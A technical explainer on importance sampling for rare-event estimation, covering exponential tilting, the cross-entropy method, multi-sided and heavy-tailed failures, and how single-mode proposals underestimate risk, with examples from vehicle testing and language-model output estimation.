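# Parametric hazard proposals and the failure modes they miss

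## How rare hazards are sampled, and three ways a hazard can be out of reach

Rare-event simulation is the branch of statistics and reliability engineering that studies failures too infrequent to occur when a system, or a computer model of it, is run under ordinary conditions. Insurers use it to estimate the chance of ruin, and telecommunications engineers use it to estimate the chance that a network rejects a call. More recently, testers of self-driving vehicles and language models have used it to find behaviour that does not show up in ordinary trials.

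Testers usually sample rare hazards by replacing the nominal distribution, a probability model of the conditions assumed to arise in normal operation, with a proposal distribution that makes dangerous conditions more likely. Classical methods choose the proposal from a parametric family, a set of distributions that share one fixed form, such as Gaussians, and differ only in a few numbers, such as the mean and variance. These proposals are easy to fit and sample, but their fixed form limits which hazards they can favour, so some hazards are never found however long the computer runs.

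### Why plain simulation rarely meets a rare failure

In plain Monte Carlo simulation the tester draws N conditions from the nominal distribution, runs the system under each, and reports the fraction of runs that fail. The answer is right on average but noisy. If p is the true failure probability, the relative error (the standard error of the estimate divided by the estimate) is

√((1 − p) / (N p)) ≈ 1 / √(N p).

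In N runs with failure probability p, the tester can expect to see Np failures. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of failures observed and hardly at all on the number of uneventful runs. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures. When the failure probability is one in a million, reducing it to 1% takes 10¹⁰ runs (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013, *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*).

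If a hazard has probability p, an estimate from far fewer than 1/p runs is almost always exactly zero. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that such a zero does not show whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated another vehicle cutting in ahead of a commercial self-driving truck, with random errors in the truck's reading of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 plain runs, which took 26 hours, the truck never collided. This is weak evidence of safety, since a truck that collided once in 700 runs on average would get through 2,000 without a collision about 6% of the time. Warner and colleagues then trained two directed searches on 1,000 runs each. In 300 further runs, one produced collisions 94.6%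 of the time and the other 3.1%.

### Importance sampling and the ideal proposal

Importance sampling lets the tester draw from a dangerous proposal and still estimate the failure probability in normal operation. Write f(x) for the nominal density of a condition x and g(x) for its density under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by g changes nothing:

p = ∫ 1{x fails} f(x) dx = ∫ 1{x fails} [f(x) / g(x)] g(x) dx.

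The tester therefore draws X₁, …, X_N from g and computes

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1{Xᵢ fails} W(Xᵢ), where W(x) = f(x) / g(x).

The weight W is the likelihood ratio, so a failure that the proposal makes ten times as common counts for a tenth as much. This correction ties the result to the nominal distribution, so any mistake in that distribution carries over into the result. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an explainer from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, states that the result holds only if the simulator resembles the real system well enough and the nominal distribution is appropriate.

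The proposal g must also have positive density wherever a failure has positive nominal density. If g is zero on part of the failure set, the estimate converges to the nominal probability of the rest. It is then too low by the nominal probability of the missing part, and increasing N does not correct this.

A proposal with positive density everywhere can still give an unusable estimate. Owen (2018), in the lectures *Monte Carlo*, takes a software project of ten tasks with random durations and estimates how often it will run past 70 days. Plain simulation gave 2 overruns in 10,000 draws. Owen first quadrupled the average length of every task, but the weights became so uneven that 10,000 draws were equivalent to about five equally weighted ones, and a single draw had 43% of the total weight. Quadrupling only the four tasks on the critical path (the chain in which any delay postpones the finish)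 worked far better. With 200,000 draws, the estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about a sixth of the plain simulation's estimate, with roughly 1/1,200 of the variance. The second proposal worked because Owen knew before sampling which tasks were on the critical path.

There is a best possible proposal:

g*(x) = 1{x fails} f(x) / p.

Under g* every draw is a failure and every draw has the weight p, so the estimate has no variance and one draw is enough. *Rare Event Simulation Techniques* (Blanchet and Lam, 2011) describes g* as the conditional distribution of events given that the rare event happens, which is the nominal distribution restricted to failures and rescaled. Testers can't use g* directly because its formula contains p, the number they want to estimate, so it serves as a target. If the system has several failure regions, meaning separate connected sets of conditions under which it fails, g*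 covers all of them, each in proportion to its nominal probability.

### Exponential tilting

The oldest way to build a proposal from the nominal distribution is to multiply the density by an exponential and renormalise:

f_θ(x) = exp(θx − ψ(θ)) f(x), where ψ(θ) = log ∫ exp(θx) f(x) dx.

A positive θ moves probability towards large x, and a negative θ moves it towards small x. The likelihood ratio is exp(ψ(θ) − θx). In Blanchet and Lam's two examples, the tilted distribution stays in the same family. A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 becomes a Gaussian with mean θ and variance 1, and an exponential distribution with mean 1 becomes one with mean 1/(1 − θ), provided θ is below 1. Tilting requires the integral in ψ(θ) to be finite. For a heavy-tailed distribution, whose tail decays more slowly than any exponential, the integral is infinite for every positive θ, so the distribution can't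 be tilted towards large x.

Tilting rescales the nominal probabilities, so where f(x) is zero, f_θ(x) is zero for every θ. Suppose a drone's nominal wind model covers speeds from 0 to 20 metres per second. Tilting can concentrate the samples near 20, but no value of θ produces a wind of 25.

The tester could drop tilting and choose a proposal that includes 25. The drone might then crash, and an engineer would want to know about it. But the crash would add nothing to the estimated failure probability, because its weight is f(25)/g(25) = 0. This holds for every proposal, parametric or not, because the estimate assumes that such winds do not occur.

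A nominal model can also do harm by giving a possible event far too low a probability. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that leaving out even a small correlation between successive time steps can make a real failure undiscoverable. Suppose each gust has an independent 10% chance of being strong. Ten strong gusts in a row then have probability 10⁻¹⁰. If one strong gust doubles the chance that the next is strong, the run of ten becomes about 500 times more likely.

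### The cross-entropy method

Tilting leaves open which θ to use, and a distribution with many variables needs many such numbers. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s, finds them by trial. It looks for the member f(x; v) of a parametric family that lies closest to the ideal proposal g*, where v stands for the family's parameters and u for their nominal values. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∫ g*(x) ln[g*(x) / f(x; v)] dx. Only the denominator inside the logarithm depends on v, so minimising the divergence amounts to maximising

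∫ 1{x fails} f(x; u) ln f(x; v) dx.

The unknown p was only a constant factor and has dropped out. The tester can now approximate the integral from samples, except that the first sample will usually contain no failures at all. The way round this is to start with a milder event. The method needs a score S(x) that measures how dangerous a condition is, with failure at S(x) ≥ γ. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, set out the procedure as follows:

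1. Begin with the nominal parameters, v₀ = u.
2. In round t, draw N conditions from f(x; vₜ₋₁), run the system and score each one.
3. Keep the most dangerous fraction ρ, typically between 1% and 10%. The lowest score among them becomes the threshold γₜ. If it exceeds γ, use γ and keep every draw that reaches it.
4. Refit the family to the retained draws by weighted maximum likelihood: choose vₜ to maximise Σ W(Xᵢ) ln f(Xᵢ; v) over those draws, with W(x) = f(x; u) / f(x; vₜ₋₁).
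5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches γ. Then draw a larger sample from the final proposal and estimate p by importance sampling.

Their worked example is a small network of five links whose lengths are exponentially distributed. Failure means that the shortest route across the network is at least 2 units long. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the search took five rounds. The threshold was about 0.58 after the first round, passed 1 in the second and 1.5 in the third, and reached 2 in the fifth. By then the mean length of link 1 had grown from 0.25 to about 1.69, and that of link 2 from 0.4 to about 1.9. The means of links 4 and 5 had grown to between two and three times their nominal values, while that of link 3 had risen only from 0.1 to about 0.13. The search had automatically found something like what Owen had to know about the critical path. A final sample of 100,000 draws gave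 a probability of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. Plain simulation needed 10⁸ draws and about 2,000 times the computing time for the same precision.

The refit in step 4 is simple for what statisticians call exponential families, which include the Gaussian, exponential, Poisson and binomial distributions. Their densities have the form

f(x; η) = h(x) exp(η·t(x) − A(η)),

where t(x) is a short list of summary quantities (x and x² for a one-dimensional Gaussian). The derivative of ln f with respect to η is t(x) − ∇A(η), and ∇A(η) equals the average of t(X) under the distribution with parameter η. Setting the weighted sum of derivatives to zero gives

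E_η[t(X)] = Σ W(Xᵢ) t(Xᵢ) / Σ W(Xᵢ),

with both sums over the retained draws. The new proposal is thus the member of the family whose moments match the weighted moments of the dangerous draws.

The matching Gaussian preserves only the mean and variance of the dangerous draws. Suppose those draws form two equally weighted clusters, at −4 and +4. Their mean is 0 and their variance is a little over 16, so the Gaussian is densest at 0, where there were no dangerous draws.

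### Three ways a hazard can be out of reach

A hazard can be out of reach because no variable expresses it. Warner and colleagues varied only the error in the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. No setting of that error can give the truck a burst tyre, put a pedestrian on the road, or cause a wrong reading of the other vehicle's speed or heading. They leave speed and heading errors to future work. These hazards are unmodelled, and so is the 25-metre wind, because it lies outside its variable's range. People fix the variables and their ranges before the first draw. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Black box safety validation*, the model of disturbances comes either from expert knowledge or from real-world data. The results don't reveal what the model omits. The estimate can be correct for the model and have a tiny relative error. More computing will only make it more precise, so somebody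 has to think of the missing variable and add it.

In other cases the variables can express the hazard, but no distribution in the family concentrates on it. One of Wu and Hilton's samplers for language models adjusts the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt separately, according to the token's average effect on the output they are looking for. They note that this may fail when the output depends on a combination of tokens that look harmless individually, for instance when it appears only if the last two tokens are the same.

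A smaller, invented example shows why more sampling doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a system reads random eight-digit hexadecimal codes and fails whenever the second half repeats the first, which happens for one code in 65,536. The ideal proposal is uniform over the repeating codes, and in those codes every position still takes all sixteen digits equally often. A family that treats the eight positions as independent can match only those frequencies, so fitting it to even a perfect sample from the ideal proposal gives the nominal distribution, which is where the search started. The family does contain a proposal that always produces 3A7F3A7F and so always causes a failure, but it reaches only one of the 65,536 failing codes. Solving the problem requires changing the family, either by letting positions depend on one another or by using a mixture proposal, which is a weighted sum of several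 simpler distributions.

The remaining possibility is that the family could have concentrated on the hazard and the search lost it. If a failure region holds a share q of the proposal's probability mass, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

For q = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance that no draw lands in the region is 37%. In the cross-entropy method, an early miss tends to make later ones more likely, because the next refit uses only the existing draws and may move the proposal away from the missed region. The final estimate is then likely to be too low, and its standard error doesn't reveal the problem, since a region without draws contributes to neither. Lipkis and Agogino report the same tendency to underestimate when sampling concentrates in one failure mode. They suggest also running plain simulation to get an independent upper bound, which is sound but coarse.

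With discrete variables the loss can become permanent. De Boer and colleagues warn that a probability which reaches 0 or 1 during refitting will often stay there. In one of their examples, the search has to recover a string of ten binary digits, and each round keeps the best 5 of 50 draws. After one round, four of the ten probabilities had frozen, all at the correct value. But one time in sixteen, five random draws will all agree on a digit that has no effect on the score, so a probability can also freeze by chance. To prevent this, they move the probabilities only part of the way to the new fit in each round. The same precaution makes sense when the loop chooses the conditions an agent trains on.

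A search may also settle on poor parameters without losing a region outright. Kroese and colleagues took 80 independent yes/no variables, each "yes" with probability 0.1, and asked how often at least 48 come up "yes". The true answer is about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸, and the family's best member raises every probability to 0.6. After five rounds of 10,000 draws, the cross-entropy method produced a proposal that gave 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated relative error of 0.3, which puts it more than five standard errors below the true answer. When they used a random-walk technique to draw directly from the ideal proposal and fitted the same family to those draws, they got 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with a relative error of 0.01, so the family itself was adequate.

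The truck tests also show this kind of loss, in a search that does not use the cross-entropy method. The search with the 94.6% collision rate used adaptive stress testing, which rewards a learning agent for causing probable collisions, and its failures all followed a similar pattern. The other search, which retrained a generative model on the most dangerous samples, varied the same position errors but found more diverse collisions, so the choice of variables did not limit the first search. Lipkis and Agogino attribute such narrowing to the objective of adaptive stress testing, which rewards the single most probable failure. With enough training, the best solutions all become minor variations on that failure.

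## Exponential tilting of a random sum that can fail in two ways, or by one large jump

In the truck tests, nobody knew what share of the possible collisions the narrower search had missed. For sums of independent random terms, the missed share of failures can be calculated exactly. Exponential tilting became well regarded through its use on these sums, which are also where mathematicians first proved that it can fail.

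### One limit

Siegmund (1976), in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*, studied a running total sₙ = x₁ + … + xₙ that starts at zero and stops when it leaves an interval. Statisticians use such totals to add up evidence until they have enough to decide. Suppose the total drifts downwards on average, so it normally leaves at the bottom. The rare error is reaching the upper limit b first.

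The steps in Siegmund's problem have densities of the form exp(θx − Ψ(θ)) with respect to a fixed measure. The nominal value of θ is some u < 0. If the tester draws the steps with another value θ, a run that stops after T steps at the total s_T has the weight

exp{(u − θ)s_T − T(Ψ(u) − Ψ(θ))}.

T varies from run to run, which would normally spread the weights out. Siegmund removed T from the weight by choosing θ = w, the positive number for which Ψ(w) = Ψ(u). The weight is then exp(−(w − u)s_T). A run counts as an error only if s_T is at least b, so the weight of an error is at most exp(−(w − u)b).

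For normal steps with variance 1, Ψ(θ) is θ²/2 and w is −u, so the tilt reverses the drift. If the nominal mean is −0.5 per step, the proposal has mean +0.5, and most runs reach the upper limit b unless the lower one is very close to the start. If b is 20, the runs that reach it have weights of at most e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and these weights differ only because some runs overshoot b by more than others.

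Siegmund proved that this choice is asymptotically optimal as b grows. The usual criterion, asymptotic efficiency, concerns the second moment of one draw. Let Z be the weight of a draw that fails and zero for a draw that does not. The mean of Z is the failure probability p, and its second moment E[Z²] can't be smaller than p². A proposal is asymptotically efficient if

log E[Z²] / log p → 2

as the failure becomes rarer. In plain simulation Z is either 0 or 1, so E[Z²] = p and the ratio is 1. The number of runs needed for a given relative error is roughly proportional to E[Z²]/p². For plain simulation this grows like 1/p, and for an efficient proposal it grows more slowly than any power of 1/p.

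Later work strengthened the case for the tilt. Suppose a failure occurs when the sum of n independent terms exceeds an, where a is larger than the mean of one term. The standard tilt gives each term the mean a, so the mean of the sum equals the failure threshold. Sadowsky (1996) recounts in *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities* that he and two co-authors had shown this tilt to be the only asymptotically optimal choice among all proposals that draw the terms independently from any single distribution. For this problem, restricting the proposal to a one-parameter family therefore loses no asymptotic efficiency.

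### Two limits

Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, showed how much exponential tilting depends on there being only one way to fail. In their simplest case, the sum fails if it ends above *an* or below −*an*. Large deviations theory describes how fast such probabilities shrink as *n* grows and which outcomes dominate them. Following it here means tilting towards the likelier side and ignoring the other because it is exponentially less likely.

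Let the terms be normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and let a = 3. The threshold 3 is two single-term standard deviations above the mean, and −3 is four below it. An average above 3 is therefore more likely than one below −3: its probability shrinks like exp(−2n), compared with exp(−8n) for the lower side. For these terms ψ(θ) = θ + θ²/2, and the tilt θ = 2 raises the mean to 3. The tester draws each term from a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1, and weights a run with sum Sₙ by exp(−2Sₙ + 4n).

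| | Upper side (sum above 3n) | Lower side (sum below −3n) |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal probability | exp(−2n) | exp(−8n) |
| Probability under the tilt | about 1/2 | exp(−18n) |
| Weight at the limit | exp(−2n) | exp(10n) |
| Contribution to E[Z²] | exp(−4n) | exp(2n) |
| Nominal probability at n = 5 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Probability under the tilt at n = 5 | 0.5 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| Contribution to E[Z²] at n = 5 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 1,900 |

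(The exponentials leave out factors that change more slowly with n.)

The tilt moves the terms away from the lower side, so the probability of a draw there falls to about exp(−18n), far below its nominal value. The weight of such a draw grows like exp(10n), so its contribution to the mean is about exp(10n − 18n) = exp(−8n), which is the correct probability. The second moment uses the squared weight with the same draw probability, so it grows like exp(20n − 18n) = exp(2n). Under plain simulation, the second moment is p itself, which shrinks like exp(−2n). The efficiency ratio, which should approach 2 and is 1 for plain simulation, therefore approaches −1.

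Glasserman and Wang found three kinds of bad behaviour in estimators of this type. The variance may shrink more slowly than that of plain simulation, it may grow as the failure becomes rarer, or it may be infinite. With normal terms, the outcome depends only on how far the two limits lie from the mean. Call the distance to the nearer limit d and the distance to the farther one D. The farther side then contributes

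exp{n(dD + d²/2 − D²/2)}

to the second moment. The tilt is asymptotically efficient if D is at least 3d. It becomes worse than plain simulation when D falls below about 2.73d, and below about 2.41d the second moment grows with n. In the example, D is 2d.

The variance can be infinite only if the lower tail decays more slowly than the weights grow, and normal tails decay too fast for that. Suppose instead that each term is 2 plus a standard normal variable minus an exponential variable with mean 1. The mean is again 1, and for a = 3 the upper side is still more likely. The tilt that raises the mean to 3 is θ = √2. At a large distance x below zero, the probability falls like e⁻ˣ while the weight rises like e^(1.41x), so the second moment is infinite for every n.

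### What the neglected side costs

In the normal example, the neglected side adds almost nothing to the failure probability, and at n = 5 it accounts for about one failure in 20 trillion. A tester who used the one-sided tilt for 10,000 runs would get an estimate close to 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ and report a relative error of about 2.2%. Plain simulation with the same number of runs would have a relative error of about 500% and would usually give an estimate of zero.

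The true relative error of the tilted estimate, calculated from the full second moment, is about 110,000. Nearly all of it comes from an event with probability 2.4 × 10⁻⁴¹ per draw, which no tester will ever see, so the estimate is still good for any practical purpose despite its very large relative variance.

The missing lower side matters in this example only if its failures are much worse. If an upper failure causes a loss of 1 and a lower failure causes a loss of C, the lower side accounts for most of the expected loss once C exceeds about 2 × 10¹³. The tester would also learn nothing about what a lower failure looks like, since every failure in the sample would be an upper one.

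When the two sides are closer in probability, missing one also makes the estimated failure probability noticeably too low. With 20 normal terms of mean 0.05 and variance 1, and limits at an average of ±1, the lower side accounts for 11% of the failure probability. Under the tilt towards +1, a draw lands beyond the lower limit with probability about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the tester reports about 89% of the true risk with a small standard error.

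Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, recommend comparing proposals at the number of runs a tester can carry out, since the standard error does not show that a region has no draws. They work out the case of standard normal terms with limits at +1 and −1.2 and a tilt towards +1. For n = 30, their formula implies that the error shrinks as usual for roughly the first half-million runs. It then stays near 0.1%, the share of the missing side, because the tilt starts to draw that side only after about 3 × 10³¹ runs. Although the tilt has the higher variance, it is the better estimator up to about 2 × 10¹² runs, after which plain simulation is more accurate.

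Choosing the tilt by its variance can also mislead. Dieker and Mandjes (2003), in *On Asymptotically Efficient Simulation Of Large Deviation Probabilities*, average n pairs of independent standard normal variables, with failure if the first average reaches 1.5 or the second reaches 1. The number of runs needed for a fixed relative error grows like exp(Cn), where C is 1/2 for plain simulation and 7/8 for the standard tilt, which moves the second mean to 1. The tilt with the smallest C, 1/12, moves the two means only to 1/6 and 2/3. They report that a billion runs with this tilt at n = 50 gave no failures. That can't be right for the example as they analyse it, because the second average would have mean 2/3 and standard deviation 0.14, so it should reach 1 in about 0.9% of runs. A simulation that counted a failure only when both averages were large would explain the zero.

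The same kind of compromise exists in Glasserman and Wang's normal example. If the tester raises the mean from 1 to 2 instead of 3, the second moment shrinks like exp(−3.5n), which is close to the ideal exp(−4n) and much better than plain simulation. But at n = 5 the chance of drawing the lower side is still only 2.5 × 10⁻²⁹. The variance improves because the weights on that side are smaller. The upper side comes up in 1.3% of draws instead of half, and the relative error the tester would see after 10,000 runs rises from 2.2% to about 10%.

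### A tilt for each side

Glasserman and Wang's fix gives each side its own tilt. In the example, the tester estimates the upper probability with terms of mean 3 and the lower probability with terms of mean −3, and adds the results. Each estimate now involves only one limit, as in Siegmund's problem. The lower estimate's second moment shrinks like exp(−16n), so it no longer affects the total. The tester can also toss a coin before each run to choose the tilt, which gives a mixture proposal. Choi and Glynn note that this mixture is asymptotically efficient. About half the runs go to each side, so weights on the upper side are roughly twice what they were.

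Blanchet and Lam describe a version that updates the tilt at each step. Their walk moves in two dimensions, drifts downwards in both, and fails if either coordinate reaches its limit. Before each step, the sampler uses the current position to compute how likely each limit is to be the one crossed, then tilts the step towards both in those proportions. If the first few steps happen to favour the second limit, the tilt shifts towards it too, so no run crosses that limit with an enormous weight.

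All these repairs require a list of the ways to fail. The definition of the two-sided sum includes this list, so one could object that the example is rigged, since nobody who had written down two limits would tilt towards only one. But Glasserman and Wang's argument doesn't depend on this sum alone, because they also constructed counterexamples from level-crossing problems, the type that Siegmund had solved. In all their examples, the rare event can occur in more than one way, and the standard analysis keeps only the most likely one.

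The definition of a failure doesn't always list the ways it can happen. If failure means that a hundred customers are waiting somewhere in a network of two queues, it may occur because the first queue filled up, or the second, or both. Blanchet and Lam write that difficulties in turning large deviations theory into efficient proposals proved to be the norm, especially for queueing networks. Sadowsky similarly concluded that, for tilting in general, a single tilt is usually not optimal unless the failure set has a dominating point, which is a most probable failure with the rest of the set lying beyond it.

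### One large jump

So far every term has had a light tail, meaning it falls at least exponentially fast. Insurance claims and file sizes often have heavy tails, which can't be tilted towards large values. Any workaround, such as cutting off the tail or fitting another family, must also reproduce the way heavy-tailed sums fail, which differs from the light-tailed case.

The Pareto distribution, with P(X > x) = x^(−α) for x of at least 1, is a simple heavy-tailed distribution. When α = 2, each term has mean 2, so the sum of ten independent terms has mean 20. We want the probability that this sum exceeds 1,000.

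One term can do it alone. The other nine usually add up to about 18, so the tenth has to exceed about 982. Any of the ten can be the large one, which gives a probability of about

10 × 982⁻² ≈ 1.04 × 10⁻⁵.

Two terms of at least 500 would also make the sum this large, but with only 45 possible pairs, the probability is about 45 × (500⁻²)² = 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, some 14,000 times smaller than for one term of at least 1,000. The probability that all ten terms are at least 100 is 10⁻⁴⁰. When the sum is this large, one term typically makes up about 98% of it or more. Blanchet and Lam state the general result that, for non-negative terms with power-law tails, the probability that a single term exceeds a high level, given that the sum does, approaches 1 as the level rises.

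By contrast, when ten exponential terms with the same mean of 2 have a given total, every division of that total among them is equally likely, and the largest term averages 29% of it. An exponential tilt imitates this well because it makes every term somewhat larger. It would poorly imitate a heavy-tailed failure, in which nine terms look ordinary and one is very large.

The probability also depends on the choice of tail. The sum of the ten exponential terms exceeds 1,000 with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁹⁹, compared with about 10⁻⁵ for the Pareto terms. Both models have the same mean, and a tester with a few dozen observations might not be able to tell which is right. If the tester chose the wrong one, the importance sampling estimate would be wrong too.

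### Hazard-rate twisting

The closest replacement for exponentially tilting a variable X is to tilt its hazard function, Λ(x) = −log P(X > x), evaluated at X. If X is continuous, Λ(X) is exponential with mean 1 and can be tilted. Tilting it by θ raises the tail probability of X to the power 1 − θ. Juneja, Shahabuddin and Chandra (1999) applied this kind of change to heavy-tailed random walks in *Simulating Heavy Tailed Processes Using Delayed Hazard Rate Twisting*. "Delayed" twisting leaves the distribution unchanged up to some point and makes only the part beyond it heavier. Huang and Shahabuddin (2003), in *Rare-event, heavy-tailed simulations using hazard function transformations*, pointed out that hazard rate twisting amounts to exponential tilting of the transformed variable.

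For a Pareto term the hazard function is α log x, so twisting lowers α. In the example, the best common α for the ten terms is close to 1. With 10,000 runs, this cuts the relative error from about 310% in plain simulation to about 41%, but the twisted sum still exceeds 1,000 in only about 1% of runs. To make one huge term likely, the proposal has to make all ten heavier-tailed, and every term that still comes out ordinary adds noise to the weight.

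For a fixed number of terms, twisting becomes asymptotically efficient if α keeps falling in the right way as the level rises, but convergence is slow. In the example, the ratio log E[Z²]/log p is about 1.35 at a level of 1,000 and 1.5 at a level of a million. Fitting the exponent by the cross-entropy method doesn't solve the problem, because the ideal proposal has one large term in a random position. As with the repeating codes, a family of independent terms can match only each term's marginal distribution. Here a perfect fit would give every term an exponent of about 0.84.

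### Calculating the jump

Asmussen and Kroese (2004), in *Improved Algorithms for Rare Event Simulation with Heavy Tails*, avoid sampling the jump at all. Some term has to be the largest, and by symmetry each is equally likely to be. So the probability that the sum exceeds u is n times the probability that it exceeds u and the last term is the largest. Their method draws the first n − 1 terms from the nominal distribution. If these have sum Sₙ₋₁ and maximum Mₙ₋₁, the last term must exceed both Mₙ₋₁ and u − Sₙ₋₁. The chance of that can be read off the tail formula, and each run returns

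n P(X > max(Mₙ₋₁, u − Sₙ₋₁)).

This is conditional Monte Carlo, which replaces part of a simulation with an exact conditional probability. In the Pareto example, a run whose nine terms sum to 18 returns 1.04 × 10⁻⁵, and one whose terms sum to 30 returns about 2.5% more. The result can never exceed 10⁻³, because the larger of the two thresholds is always at least 100. A handful of runs usually gets within a few per cent, whereas twisting had an error of 41% after 10,000 runs.

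The method needs an exact formula for the tail, exchangeable terms, and a failure condition simple enough to solve for the last term. A sum meets the last requirement, but a driving simulator normally doesn't, because no formula gives the size of disturbance at which the truck would crash. Asmussen and Kroese also offer an estimator that applies importance sampling only to the last term. It relies on the same identity, so it still needs the terms to be exchangeable.

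### Proposals that depend on the current position

In many problems, the number of terms in the sum is not fixed. For example, an insurer's net losses form a random walk that drifts downwards because premiums exceed claims on average, and the insurer is ruined if the walk ever rises above the initial reserve u. When claims are light-tailed, Siegmund's tilt estimates the probability of ruin by drawing every step from one altered distribution.

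Bassamboo, Juneja and Zeevi (2005), in *Importance Sampling Simulation in the Presence of Heavy Tails*, proved that nothing of the kind can be efficient with power-law tails. Their main theorem concerns the probability that the walk exceeds u before it first falls below zero, and they extend the negative result to ruin. An earlier result had shown that changing the parameters of a Pareto or Weibull distribution isn't enough. Theirs covers every proposal that draws the steps independently from one distribution, including distributions that belong to no parametric family. If the upper tail falls like x^(−α) and the lower tail at least as fast, the efficiency ratio can't exceed

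2 − 1/(1 + α)

in the limit. For α = 2 this is 1.67, so the number of runs for a fixed relative error must grow at least roughly like p^(−1/3). That could still be far better than plain simulation, where it grows like 1/p.

The proof compares two kinds of path. In the first, the walk jumps over u on its first step. To sample these paths well, the proposal must give jumps of that size a substantial probability, which leaves less for smaller steps. In the second, the walk takes many medium-sized steps and then jumps. The proposal gives each medium-sized step too little probability, so each one multiplies the weight by more than 1, and over many steps the product becomes enormous. Paths of the second kind are less likely, but they ruin the variance, as the less likely route to failure does in the two-sided sum.

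The theorem does not rule out a proposal that changes with the position of the walk. Blanchet and Lam start from the ideal proposal, which is the walk conditioned on eventual ruin. When the steps are heavy-tailed, the first few steps of this conditioned walk look almost exactly as they do nominally, and the jump may come much later. They therefore draw each step from a mixture. With a small probability the step is a jump large enough to cover most or all of the remaining distance, and otherwise it is an ordinary step. For a walk with mean step −μ at distance r below the limit, the jump probability is about μ(α − 1)/r.

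With μ = 1, α = 2 and a reserve of 1,000, the sampler jumps with probability 1/1,000 at the first step. This probability falls as the walk drifts away from the limit, but slowly enough that every run eventually jumps. About half the runs have jumped by step 1,000. Blanchet and Lam turn off importance sampling close to the limit, because the approximations behind it hold only farther away. With suitable settings, the estimator is strongly efficient, meaning that the number of runs needed for a given relative error stays bounded however rare ruin becomes.

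To compute the jump probability, the sampler needs the tail P(X > t), its integral from r to infinity, and the mean step. Errors in these change the proposal, but the weights correct for them on average as long as they use the nominal model exactly. A poor approximation can still make the error bars unreliable. Bassamboo and colleagues tested a related scheme on a queue with Pareto service times, using 500,000 runs in each of 18 settings, and compared the estimates with exact calculations. At a buffer size of 1,000, all nine 95% confidence intervals contained the true overflow probability. At a buffer size of 100, where the large-buffer approximation is less accurate, three of the nine missed it. One of those three had a stated half-width of only 0.54%, so the estimate would have looked very accurate without the exact value for comparison.

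These samplers also assume that one jump is enough to cause a failure. Suppose the insurer has ten claims from the Pareto distribution above, but a contract caps what it pays on any claim at 600. The total can then exceed 1,000 only if at least two claims are large. If a proposal forces one claim above 982 and draws the other nine from the nominal distribution, the total exceeds 1,000 only when another claim is about 384 or more, which happens in roughly one run in 16,000. The tester has to know about the cap and work out that two jumps are necessary before choosing which claims to enlarge.

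## A single Gaussian proposal that reports half the true risk

In Glasserman and Wang's two-sided sum, the neglected side added almost nothing to the failure probability. When both sides are equally likely, an estimate that neglects one misses half the failure probability. Let X be a standard normal variable, and let the system fail when X is above 3 or below −3. Each side has probability 0.00135, so the true failure probability is 0.0027.

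A tester who knows only about the upper side might use a normal proposal with mean 3 and variance 1. The weight of a draw x is then

W(x) = exp(4.5 − 3x).

About half of the 10,000 draws land above 3, each with a weight of at most e^(−4.5), or 0.011. A single draw lands below −3 with probability 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the chance that any of the 10,000 lands there is about one in 100,000. The tester almost always gets an estimate close to 0.00135, with a reported relative error of about 1.8%.

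The draws conceal nearly all of the variance. Writing Φ̄(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, the second moment of one draw is

E[Z²] = e⁹Φ̄(6) + e⁹Φ̄(0) ≈ 0.000008 + 4,051.5.

The first term comes from failures above 3 and the second from failures below −3. The true relative error of the average is √(4,051.5 / 10,000) / 0.0027, or about 236 (23,600%). The estimator is right on average only because about one experiment in 100,000 includes a draw below −3. Such a draw has a weight of at least 730,000 and raises the estimate of the probability to 73 or more.

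No sample could have shown an error this large. If a sample contains at least one failure, the relative error calculated from it can't exceed 100%, because the squares of non-negative numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum.

### What an exact cross-entropy fit would choose

The ideal proposal in this example is the normal distribution restricted to the two tails, which has mean 0 because the tails are symmetrical. If the tester fixes the variance at 1 and lets the cross-entropy method choose only the mean, an exact fit leaves the mean at 0. The proposal is then identical to the nominal distribution, so the tester gains nothing. Shifting the mean towards one tail would make samples from the other rarer.

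If the variance is free too, it has to match the average of X² over the failures:

E[X² | failure] = 1 + 3φ(3)/Φ̄(3) ≈ 10.85,

where φ is the standard normal density. The standard deviation is then about 3.29. This wide Gaussian is densest at 0, where nothing fails, but 36% of its draws are failures, divided equally between the two sides. For 10,000 draws, the proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Divergence from the ideal | Draws that fail | Typical estimate | Reported relative error | True relative error |
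|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 5.9 | 0.27% | 0.0027 | 19% | 19% |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 10.4 | 50% | 0.00135 | 1.8% | 23,600% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3.29 | 2.2 | 36% | 0.0027 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Equal mixture centred at 3 and −3 | 1.3 | 50% | 0.0027 | 1.8% | 1.8% |

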